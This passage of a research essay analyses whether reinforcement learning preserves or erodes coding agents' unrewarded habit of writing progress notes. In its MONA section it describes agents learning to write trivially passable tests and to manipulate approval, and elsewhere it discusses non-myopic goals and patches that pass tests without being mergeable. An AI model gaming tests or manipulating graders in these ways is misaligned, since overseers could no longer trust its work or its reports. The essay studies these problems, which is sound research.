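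A per-token penalty also changes the notes the model still writes. If the penalty is 0.005 for a short note and 0.025 for a long one, then at $\beta=0.01$ the odds of the long one relative to the short one fall by a factor of about seven. The failed database change may be the first thing the model leaves out, since explaining it takes more words than reporting that the tests pass.

Where the model writes can also matter. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) applies a length penalty to each turn separately, exempting the final turn that counts towards training. The penalty reaches 0.5 for responses over 2,048 tokens, and the combined penalty for length and tool errors is then capped at 0.25. A long progress file written mid-job could therefore incur a penalty that the same text would avoid in a closing message. Such a rule could lead the model to put handoff information in final messages instead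 of files, and a later session may never see those messages.

#### Turn, time and context limits

Limits are harsher than gradual penalties because they apply the whole penalty at once. In FrogNano, an attempt that solves the task but hits the limit on context, turns, time or tokens per turn earns 0.5 instead of 1. If the progress file pushes a correct attempt over one of these limits, the attempt loses half its reward.

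Models often train under tighter limits than they work under later. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* allows 65,536 tokens of context and 60 turns in training, but 131,072 tokens and 150 turns in evaluation. The smaller budget reduces the compute needed to collect many attempts per task. A model trained this way may learn to skip notes because space is short, and keep skipping them when it has plenty.

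#### Graders that mark down extra text and files

The clearest documented threat to a progress file is the "Debug Artifact Cleanup" rule in KwaiKAT's report. It encourages the model to remove temporary scripts, validation files, logs and caches after finishing a task, so that they don't clutter the repository or interfere with later runs. The rule is one of several behaviour penalties that apply whether or not the repair succeeds. It doesn't name progress files, which aren't debugging leftovers, but a check that looks for new files outside the fix would flag PROGRESS.md along with the logs. The billing agent would then get a higher reward by deleting its handoff note.

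Cursor penalises the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. This is sensible within one task, because an abandoned list usually means abandoned work. A handoff, however, is often a list of unfinished work. The penalty seems to apply to the product's own to-do tool and might not cover a plain file, but a model could well generalise from the tool to the file. Cursor also rewards good communication, which may encourage clear closing messages and lead to some notes being rewarded.

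Other graders score how the model works. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) has a separate agent write a list of criteria for each software issue. The criteria can include staying within a reasonable number of steps and following a coherent pattern of finding the fault, editing the code and checking the result. Writing a note for a later session is not part of that pattern and uses up a step. *AiXapply* penalises changes outside the requested part of a file more heavily than mistakes within it, though its models only merge edits and have little reason to leave a handoff note.

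None of these reports measures how its rules affect the note rate. The developers had good reasons for the rules, because people dislike slow agents and cluttered repositories. But the rules show that $c=0$ is a poor default assumption for a modern coding agent, and that a developer can penalize notes without thinking about them.

### Why a surviving note is not a learned price

Without cross-episode credit, the odds formula has no term for a note's effect on the successor. A helpful note and a harmful one that start with the same odds and reduce the episode's reward by the same amount therefore also end with the same odds.

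Suppose the billing agent writes its file 55% of the time and gives up 0.02 of reward each time, as in the table's second row. Its note price is then positive, but the agent keeps writing because dropping the habit entirely would raise the KL penalty by more than it would raise the reward. The penalty preserves the reference model's habits whether or not they are useful. If the reference model had ended 60% of its jobs with a decorative banner that also lowered reward by 0.02, the trained model would draw the banner 55% of the time.

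When training gives credit for later episodes, how often the model writes a note depends on whether the note helps later. Suppose training included both projects that continue and projects that end, and the model could tell them apart. At $\beta=0.01$, it would then write a note 99% of the time when a later session benefits and 17% of the time when none does. A model that behaves this way is much closer to having learned how useful a note is.

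Even a difference of this kind may already be present in the reference model. People seldom document a script they are about to delete, so a model that imitates them might write a progress file 60% of the time for a continuing project and 30% for one the company is scrapping tonight. After training with $c=0.02$, $\beta=0.01$ and no credit, the rates would be 17% and about 5%. The agent would appear to take its reader into account, but the odds ratio would still be 3.5, as it was before training. With credit it would rise to about 1,400. A researcher would therefore have to compare the odds ratio before and after training to find out whether reinforcement learning had taught the model to give up reward for a successor's benefit.

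## Why an unrewarded habit can still grow or fade in training

The odds formula describes the endpoint of training with a KL penalty. Some researchers now leave the penalty out, and every training run stops after a limited number of updates. Under these conditions, the note rate can change even when notes don't affect the reward.

### Training without a KL penalty

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, set the KL coefficient to zero, which removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. They give three reasons: they assume that drift matters less when a program can check the answers, they expect the penalty to complicate their analysis, and they cite work in which removing it improved results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also trained without this penalty.

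But some recent work still uses the penalty. The coefficients of 0.01 and 0.006 quoted earlier come from 2026 papers, and Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, call the penalty beneficial in many practical applications. The experiments without it are academic and use models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how often large developers leave it out.

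Without the penalty, a change in the note rate caused by chance or a quirk of the algorithm lasts until something else reverses it.

### Credit by chance

All three studies used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales each reward using its group's average and standard deviation, as Golubev and colleagues did. The rescaled reward, called the advantage, makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. As Chen and colleagues point out, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the tokens in a progress file become more or less likely along with those in the repair they accompany.

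Suppose the billing agent makes eight attempts at the rounding bug. In five of them it writes a progress file, and four of those pass. Of the three attempts without a file, one passes. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each pass has an advantage of about +0.77 and each failure about −1.29. The advantages add up to about +1.8 for the five attempts with a file and about −1.8 for the other three. The update therefore makes writing a file more likely, even though the files did not help the tests pass.

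Coincidences like this are common. If a group has five passes and five files, and the two are unrelated, there are four possible results:

| Passing attempts with a file | Probability | Summed advantage of attempts with a file |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | −2.32 |
| 3 | 54% | −0.26 |
| 4 | 27% | +1.81 |
| 5 | 2% | +3.87 |

These sums average to zero when weighted by their exact probabilities. The same is true of any note that is unrelated to success. Attempts with and without a note then have the same expected advantage, which must be zero because the advantages in a group always add up to zero.

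But training adds updates together, and their total tends to grow even as their average shrinks. The sums in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Over 100 such groups, the total would typically be about 15 in either direction, and over 10,000 groups about 150, while the average per group would shrink from about 0.15 to 0.015. How far this moves the note rate depends on the size of the training steps.

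If writing notes lowers reward even slightly, the effect accumulates faster than chance variation. A loss of 0.05 in summed advantage per group would reach 500 after 10,000 groups, well beyond what chance would normally produce. Chance therefore matters most in short runs and when notes don't lower reward.

Drift towards zero is also hard to reverse. At a note rate of 1%, fewer than 8% of groups of eight contain a note, so the algorithm rarely has one to reinforce. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified choice between two options under random rewards, with small training steps. On average, the choice becomes more lopsided if the more likely option starts with a probability between 50% and about 82%, and more even if it starts above that. By this analysis, a model with a note rate of 60% would tend to move towards always or never writing notes, but it doesn't predict which.

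Notes may also correlate with success because both depend on how the agent works. Suppose half the agent's attempts are careful and half are hasty. It writes a file in 90% of the careful attempts and 30% of the hasty ones, for an overall note rate of 60%. If careful attempts pass more often, training makes them more common, and the note rate rises towards 90%. This effect doesn't average out, even though the decision to write the file still doesn't change the reward once a fix has passed.

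### Clipping and strong habits

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of attempts. Most implementations use clipping to keep these updates from going too far. Let $R$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled the batch, and let $\varepsilon$ be the clipping threshold, which Shao and colleagues set at 0.2. If the token has a positive advantage, the algorithm stops pushing its probability up once $R$ exceeds $1+\varepsilon = 1.2$. If the advantage is negative, it stops pushing the probability down once $R$ falls below $1-\varepsilon = 0.8$.

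Now suppose the rewards are random. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. With clipping, a token whose probability has risen by more than 20% gets only downward pushes, and a token whose probability has fallen by more than 20% gets only upward ones. Shao and colleagues derive the average push as

$$\mu\times\begin{cases}+\nabla R & \text{if } R<1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le R\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla R & \text{if } R>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

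where $\nabla R$ is the direction that raises the token's probability and $\mu$ is a positive number that depends on the spread of the advantages.

Clipping affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because a probability can't exceed 1. With a threshold of 0.2, the downward correction applies only when a token's probability reaches 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02, so it can only get the upward correction, as can any token that starts above about 0.83. A token that starts at 0.02 meets the downward correction at 0.024. Clipping would therefore tend to strengthen the habit of writing a progress file if the token that opens the file has a probability of 0.85, and to suppress the habit if that probability is 0.02.

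Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with rewards decided by the equivalent of a coin toss. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, though it could not run the code. The share of answers with code rose to 95.6%, and accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Answers with code had been right roughly twice as often as the others, so accuracy could improve as the habit spread.

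When the researchers removed clipping, the code habit did not grow in the same way over 650 training steps. Accuracy in those runs rose or fell depending on the random seed, much as one would expect if credit were assigned by chance.

The billing agent's reward depends on the repair, so it isn't random. But it doesn't depend on the progress file, just as the coin toss didn't depend on the code. The experiment is therefore a useful analogy for a note that doesn't affect the reward, and it suggests that a common habit could become nearly universal without being rewarded.

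It also suggests limits. Models that never wrote code before reinforcement learning didn't begin to do so. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was right in only 39.9% of those, compared with 61.5% of the rest. Rewards for correct answers made it write code less often. Such rewards also increased the mathematics model's use of code at first, but that use declined as the model got better at reasoning in plain language. Informative rewards can evidently outweigh the bias towards existing habits, and a length penalty might likewise reduce note-writing.

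#### Disputes over the result

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. In the February 2026 revision, they state more firmly that clipping can amplify behaviour learned in pretraining.

Several critics have questioned the gains in accuracy. According to Chen and colleagues, Wu and others found signs that the Qwen mathematics models had already seen problems from MATH-500, so random rewards may have brought out memorised solutions. Chen and colleagues also report that Oertell and others attributed the gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation, and found that random rewards could make reasoning worse. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a better prompt, which requires no training. Shao and colleagues' own results give this objection some support.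 Making the model begin every answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

These objections matter less for the note rate. Even if the model memorised every additional correct answer, it still wrote code more often after training that did not favour writing code.

Chen and colleagues challenge the clipping explanation. They trained the same model with random rewards and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the larger signal changes direction from one update to the next, so a small correction that usually points the same way could still add up.

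The two groups agree that clipping narrows a model's behaviour under random rewards, which is more relevant to notes. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the model's output became steadily less varied with clipping and more varied without it. Their measure covers all of the output at once, so it doesn't show which habits grew. The narrowing is reasonably well supported, but the idea that clipping would strengthen a particular habit, such as writing notes, rests mainly on the code example from one family of models.

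### How far reinforcement learning moves the model

A model trained without a KL penalty can still stay close to its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they ran dozens of versions with different settings and measured how well the models learned the new task and how much their performance fell on unrelated benchmarks. The models trained by reinforcement learning lost almost nothing on those benchmarks, while fine-tuned models that did similarly well on the new task lost a substantial amount.

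The losses depended on how far a model's output on the new task had moved from the starting model's, measured by KL divergence. A simple curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in losses among the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training examples come from. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. If 60 of the billing agent's 100 passing attempts contain a progress file, about 60% of the attempts the algorithm reinforces will contain one. Fine-tuning instead trains the agent to imitate somebody else's attempts. If only 10% of those contain a file, the agent learns to write one about 10% of the time, even if the files are unrelated to the quality of the fix.

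To check this explanation, the researchers compared four training methods on the science questions. The two that used the model's own output stayed close to the starting model, even though one of them learned only from correct answers. The two that used fixed outside examples moved further from it, although one of them also trained on wrong answers. So training on the model's own output seems to matter more for staying close to the starting model than penalizing wrong answers.

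The paper also gives a theorem for rewards that are simply 1 or 0. Under certain technical conditions, this kind of training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger=\arg\min_{\pi\in P^*\cap\Pi} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $P^*$ is the set of policies that always succeed, and $\Pi$ is the set that the model can represent. In other words, of all the ways to succeed every time, training finds the one closest to the starting model. If the model can represent any policy, the result is the same as sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures. A free note that appears in 60% of the original passing attempts then keeps its 60%, just as in the odds formula, but without a KL penalty.

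This is the best theoretical support for the view that the habit survives, but it has gaps. With a length penalty, the reward is no longer just 1 or 0, and the best-scoring attempts may be the ones without notes. The theorem also assumes that the available policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two is also available, which may not hold for a large neural network. The benchmarks tested what models could do on request. Shenfeld and colleagues also don't know whether their results extend to the largest models.

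A model can also lose most of a habit while staying close to its starting point overall. If the note rate falls from 60% to 5%, the change adds only about 0.7 to the KL divergence of a whole attempt, which may contain thousands of tokens.

For a coding agent, the results suggest that the fine-tuning before reinforcement learning may remove more notes than the later rewards do.

### Approval that looks ahead

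A grader that reads the agent's work can reward a note in the same episode. The grader may be a person or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human judgements. If people prefer a well-documented repair, the progress file raises the reward, and $c$ in the odds formula becomes negative.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, base a training method on approval of this kind. They want to stop agents from learning plans of several steps that exploit a flawed reward. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action $a$ in a situation $s$ on

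$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The algorithm does not pass reward from later steps back to the action, so the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning applied the reward for the code to the tests as well, and the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

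The steps in these experiments belong to a single episode, but the same idea could apply to a handoff note. A reviewer might give the billing agent a reward of 1 for a passing fix and another 0.05 for a file that looks useful for tomorrow's refunds session. The agent would get the extra reward whether or not that session took place.

The reviewer therefore rewards a note for how useful it looks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to manipulate the approval. A progress file with neat headings and a confident summary might therefore receive a higher reward than a plain one that explains why the database change failed. The note rate would rise, but the notes might not become more useful.

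Basing approval on the successor's results would fix this, but it would also bring back cross-episode credit. Farquhar and colleagues exclude observed outcomes from approval because these can reintroduce the incentive for the long plans they want to prevent. Developers who want useful notes may have to choose between rewarding notes for looking useful and giving agents a reason to influence later sessions.

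The essay *Non-myopia stories* argues that such rewards can give an AI goals beyond the episode. In its example, a human scores an AI's changes to a program by guessing how many new users each will attract. To score well, the AI learns to make the same forecast and chooses changes accordingly. The billing agent may only have learned what reviewers like to see, a simpler explanation that would fit its behaviour equally well. A commenter raises a similar doubt about another of the essay's examples, suggesting that training may produce only behaviour similar to what earned reward before.

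A reviewer may also mark a note down as clutter, as KwaiKAT's cleanup rule might.

### Selection among checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and later choose one to release. Suppose they have eight checkpoints of the billing agent and try each on a week-long project. Some write better progress files than others, perhaps through chance drift, and their later sessions go more smoothly. If the developers release the checkpoint with the best overall result, they favour useful notes even though training never rewarded writing them.

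*Non-myopia stories* describes a more systematic version with an imaginary AI that collects stamps. Developers train 100 copies, each rewarded only for the stamps it collects that day. Every 50 days, they replace the 50 worst copies with duplicates of the 50 best. The daily reward doesn't encourage copies to prepare for the next day, but those that happen to do so are more likely to survive. The essay cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which adding a similar outer selection loop sometimes produced behaviour that brought benefits after the episode ended.

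It adds that engineers do something similar when they adjust training settings, but that this selection may be too weak to matter. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the note rates of the eight checkpoints have a standard deviation of five percentage points and a correlation of 0.3 with the results of the week-long trial. Choosing the checkpoint with the best trial result would raise the note rate by only about two points on average. The gain could build up over several rounds of training if each round began from the checkpoint chosen in the previous one.

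Selection of this kind favours leaving notes only when the notes are useful, since an ignored or misleading file wouldn't improve the trial's result. It could equally favour a checkpoint that rarely leaves notes but quickly works out a project's state from the code. If developers choose checkpoints by their scores on isolated bug fixes, leaving notes gives a checkpoint no advantage.

### Which view each route favours

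Learning from the model's own attempts gives the clearest reason to expect an unrewarded habit to survive, provided that writing notes doesn't lower the reward. Clipping may strengthen a strong habit and weaken a weak one, so it could widen the difference that pretraining left between two models. Chance supports neither view, but it could easily mislead someone who studied a single training run, because a repeat with another random seed might move the note rate the other way.

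Approval and selection among checkpoints can keep notes common, but this doesn't show that the pretraining prior has persisted through reinforcement learning, because in both cases developers have started to favour notes, perhaps without meaning to. To test the prior, a researcher would need graders that ignore notes, checkpoints chosen without regard to later sessions, and several runs with different seeds. If the average note rate still fell under those conditions, the most likely cause would be the extra work of writing them.

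## Reader-serving text that suffers when only the result is scored

Handoff notes, readable reasoning, and the documentation in a code change can all help a reader without raising a test score. Researchers have measured the last two in models whose training puts heavy weight on results. If training made such text worse even when writing it didn't reduce the reward, the case for erosion would be much stronger than theory alone can make it.

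### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required tags, not on whether anyone could read the reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's responses could switch between languages or lack the Markdown formatting that would highlight the answer.

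This alone doesn't show that training made the text less readable, because the base model may have written just as badly. A smaller experiment in the same paper is more informative. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a language-consistency reward, which was the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. Consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but held steady with it. The reward left the model's mathematics performance about the same and made its coding performance slightly worse.

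This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken a reader-friendly habit and that a modest reward can preserve it. Whether this applies to a free progress file depends on why the habit declined.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, found a likely reason: answers that mixed Chinese and English tended to score higher. They gave a set of mathematics problems to successive checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO.

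| Training step | Answers that mixed languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | none |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | none |

Up to step 800, answers that mixed languages scored 0.14 to 0.26 higher than the rest, so GRPO reinforced mixing. The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 1/64, so each row may represent as few as 64 answers. If so, the reversal at step 1,200 rests on nine answers in one language. This small model's frequent mixing is also odd, since the problems were in English and the larger models that Li and colleagues tested almost never mixed languages on English problems.

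To test whether mixing languages caused the higher scores of mixed answers, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, from using English when it answered problems in Chinese. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH-500 but rose on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Mixing therefore helped on one set of problems and hurt on the other, though Li and colleagues add that blocking tokens may itself hurt performance.

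Keeping to one language usually lowered the reward, so $c$ in the odds formula was usually positive. Because the reward favoured text that was harder to read, we would expect the decline in consistency from both theory and common sense. The decline is much weaker evidence about a progress file that takes only spare tokens.

#### Exceptions across models

Li and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the Qwen family, the base model mixed languages on 14.8% of the Chinese problems. A version trained on human-written answers and human preferences did so on 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, which was also trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, did so on 77.4%. The rate fell to 29.2% in its successor, QwQ-32B, perhaps because its developers had added a constraint on language.

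The DeepSeek models don't fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek-R1, the later model that DeepSeek trained with the consistency reward. This contradicts DeepSeek's own account. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how they generated answers, always taking the most likely next token. The DeepSeek base model mixed languages on 32.2% of the problems, but they disregard this figure because its output rambled so much. Their measurements therefore don't confirm that reinforcement learning made R1-Zero mix languages more often than its base model.

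They call their claim about training stages preliminary because the models trained on checkable answers had usually gone through other training too. DeepSeek's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model is stronger evidence, since it compared the same model with and without the extra reward.

#### An anchor that moves

DeepSeek's training objective included a KL penalty, but such a penalty may give little protection. In the published settings for a 32-billion-parameter version of R1-Zero, the coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty measured drift from the model's latest habits.

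Suppose a note lowers the reward by only 0.001. If training reached its optimum before each replacement of the anchor, the odds of writing a note would fall by a factor of about 2.7 each time. This version trained for over 10,000 steps, enough for about 25 such reductions. Real training probably wouldn't reach the optimum every 400 steps, but the reductions would still accumulate. An anchor that moves in this way slows the loss of a habit that lowers the reward, but it doesn't limit how rare the habit can become.

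### Reasoning that another reader can use

Reasoning can be fluent and in a single language yet omit a step the reader needs, so estimates of how much legibility a model has lost depend on how researchers measure it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) reports that Jose's 2025 study of illegible reasoning used an AI judge to look for semantically meaningless text. Such a judge can catch gibberish but may miss a gap in coherent text.

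Roytburg and colleagues instead tested the text on models that had to work from it. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before its answer, from 12 open models working on mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic problems. They then had two much weaker models continue from the opening part of each trace, using lengths from the first 2% up to the whole trace. A trace's transfer utility is the weaker models' average accuracy across all these lengths. This is close to measuring how well a successor does with an unfinished piece of work, although it doesn't subtract what the weaker model could have done alone.

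The models that solved the most problems tended to write less useful traces. The correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was −0.39, and −0.37 after controlling for trace length. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy at 81% but ranked eleventh of twelve in transfer utility. Gemma-3-12B, from Google, wrote about 690 tokens per trace, roughly an eighth as many as the wordiest model, and ranked seventh.

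Some models are large exceptions to this trend. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 tied for the highest accuracy after the two GPT-OSS models, at 70%, and ranked first and third in transfer utility. Magistral-Small had a middling accuracy of 62% but ranked last in transfer utility. The correlation of −0.39 counts each model's results on each problem set separately. If we use only the twelve models' overall ranks, the correlation is about −0.17, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship with so few models.

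These results are weak support for erosion because they compare different models, which vary in size, training data and much else, rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1's good result may reflect the readable examples and the language-consistency reward used in its training. The study does show that a model can give good answers without useful explanations, or useful explanations without good answers.

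Roytburg and colleagues also found that the scores of open-source reward models did not track transfer utility, or how much a piece of reasoning helps a weaker reader. A grader used to approve handoff notes in the episode that produces them may be no better at predicting which notes will help a later session.

#### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

The reward acted on language mixing because mixing affected the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines cases where the reasoning seems to make little difference. Two of its measures are how much a model's answer changes when the researchers cut the reasoning short and whether an outside verifier can recover the answer from the reasoning. On some tasks, a small Qwen model scored low on both after training on outcome rewards.

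The paper's explanation is that models can solve many of the tasks without writing out any reasoning. Training can then raise accuracy without shaping the text. The reasoning written for these tasks is more like the billing agent's progress file than mixed-language reasoning is, because the model could get much the same reward whether it wrote the text well or badly.

If the explanation is right, the result doesn't fully support either view. Text that doesn't affect the answer isn't subject to the pressure that made DeepSeek's smaller model less consistent, so a habit inherited from pretraining is more likely to survive. But the reasoning was of little use to an outside reader, and notes might also survive training without being usable. A low score at the end of training also shows a decline only if the score was higher at the start.

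### Code that passes its tests without documentation

A handoff note is more like the documentation in a code change than like reasoning. People write that documentation for whoever works on the code next, and tests usually don't check it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with human review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, 38% of the agent's attempts passed the tests written by the projects' programmers. METR's reviewers then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge.

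Thirteen of the 15 tasks needed documentation, and in 11 of those the reviewers found that key documentation was missing or did not meet the project's standards. Passing the tests made little difference, since they found this fault in three of the four changes that passed and eight of the nine that failed. They found inadequate tests in 14 of all 15 changes. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish a change that had already passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers took to do these tasks from scratch.

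METR suggests that training on automatically checkable rewards may improve code more than the text around it, because developers can't easily write an automatic test for good documentation. The prompt may also have contributed to the gap. It told the agent to test its work and to write detailed testing instructions for a reviewer who knew little about the project, but it did not mention documentation. Still, both projects are heavily documented, so the agent should have been able to infer the need from the surrounding files, and these conditions favoured a documentation habit learned in pretraining.

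Still, the result can't show that reinforcement learning reduced the documentation, because METR tested only the finished model. If the base model behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have adequately documented two of the same 13 changes, training would have left the rate unchanged. If it would have documented eight, training would have removed most of the habit, and if it would have documented none, training would have improved the rate slightly. METR's figures also combine missing documentation with inadequate documentation, which would be different failures in a handoff note.

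Rewarding careful work may also reinforce the unrewarded habits that go with it. In this sample, METR's reviewers saw no clear difference in documentation between passing and failing attempts. With 13 cases they could have missed a moderate difference, but there is no reason in the data to think that rewarding success did much to reinforce documentation.

#### The larger review in 2026

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) covers more models and uses reviewers who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they were not told which patches were written by AI.

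The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed the models' acceptance rates as a percentage of that figure. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

This result is less informative about documentation than the smaller study. The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting a patch were that it didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or had poor code quality. None of these reasons isolates documentation, and METR told the maintainers to ignore requirements for new tests. METR also kept miscellaneous debugging files out of the review because nobody had told the agents to delete them. The maintainers might therefore never have seen an unrequested progress file that an agent left beside its patch.

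The comparison between models offers some evidence against a general decline. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests don't score. GPT-5, which came out at a similar time, had substantially weaker code quality than the Anthropic models. But the developers may have rewarded code quality directly, in which case the improvement wouldn't show that an unrewarded habit had survived.

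METR found that adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly under human review, but the standard error was 5.5. When it included only models that had been state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Even if the first figure is right, it would show only that unscored qualities improved more slowly than scored ones, not that they got worse.

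### How far the comparison reaches

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so any change in its wording that makes the answer more accurate will earn reward. This pressure can add text to the trace as well as make it harder to read. As R1-Zero learned during training to reconsider its work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The billing agent writes its progress file after the fix, so the file's wording is under no such pressure.

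The decline in language consistency therefore isn't direct evidence that the file would decline too. A language habit that had no effect on accuracy would be a better comparison. If such a habit also faded when the reward covered only the answer, that would greatly strengthen the case that habits can fade even when they don't lower accuracy.

Documentation has the same main weakness as the progress file, since writing it uses tokens and the tests don't check it. But documentation is part of the change the agent submits, and a project's existing files show what form it should take, while a progress file may have no example to follow. A reviewer can also mark down missing documentation right away, whereas the harm from a missing progress file appears only when the next session begins. So an agent could plausibly neglect one and not the other.

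Researchers could test this directly by giving the same unfinished source files, with the same surrounding files, to a single model's base version, fine-tuned version and several reinforcement-learning checkpoints. They could then measure how much each wrote in comments and usage instructions. They would also need to check that explanations hadn't moved from the code into the reasoning, which a later programmer may never see.

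A drop in the amount of documentation would not necessarily mean that readers had lost anything. METR's reviewers counted verbose code as a fault, and a model that stops explaining obvious lines may be improving. Researchers could check by giving the code to programmers or weaker models and measuring how well they extend it. Likewise, the billing agent's successor would lose nothing if training removed only the sentence announcing that all tests pass.

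Another complication is that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 directly to write its closing text. The examples used to start R1's training ended with a readable summary, and DeepSeek filtered out examples that were hard to follow. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. If R1 were the billing agent and ended its work with a clear account of the rounding bug, that account could come more from these examples and rewards than from the changelogs in its pretraining data.

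## Notes that deployed models write without being asked

Some deployed coding models write summary and progress files that nobody asked for. Users can see these files but not how the models were trained. Reinforcement learning may have preserved a habit learned from human text, or it may have rewarded something close to it.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin

Cognition's September 2025 account of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Devin gives the fullest description of such notes. The model wrote files such as CHANGELOG.md and SUMMARY.md, which Cognition thought were meant both for the user and for the model's own later use. It did not write to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which hold standing instructions for agents. Software often loads those two files when a session starts, so they would have been a more reliable way to pass notes to a later session, though an agent also has good reason not to change its owner's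 instructions.

Devin performed worse when it relied on these notes, partly because they left out details of the task and partly because the model "didn't know what it didn't know", including what it might need later. The billing agent could fail in the same way if it recorded the rounding fix but left out the failed database change because it sees no sign in today's session that anyone will try that change again. Cognition thought better prompts would probably improve the notes.

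The model wrote more notes as it neared the end of its context window, and used more tokens on summaries when the window was shorter. It seems to have learned to save its state before it loses its context. If it had instead learned to avoid using tokens on notes, we would expect fewer notes when tokens were scarce. Cognition, an outside company, drew the same conclusion. It guessed from the model's behaviour that Anthropic had trained the model to store its state outside the context window, and that reinforcement learning had not yet made the behaviour reliable.

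Sonnet 4.5 also rushed to finish tasks when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, and it consistently underestimated the space left. Cognition worked around this by enabling a window of a million tokens and capping actual use at 200,000, after which the model stopped taking shortcuts. The same setup would be an easy way to test whether note-writing depends on the model's estimate of its remaining space, because it changes that estimate without changing how much space the model can use. Cognition gives no figures for note-writing under the two settings.

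Cognition had not noticed these behaviours in earlier generations of models. This suggests that pretraining is not the whole explanation, since earlier models had presumably been trained on much the same changelogs and READMEs. But those models may have been too weak to work long enough for anyone to notice their notes.

### Complaints about too many files

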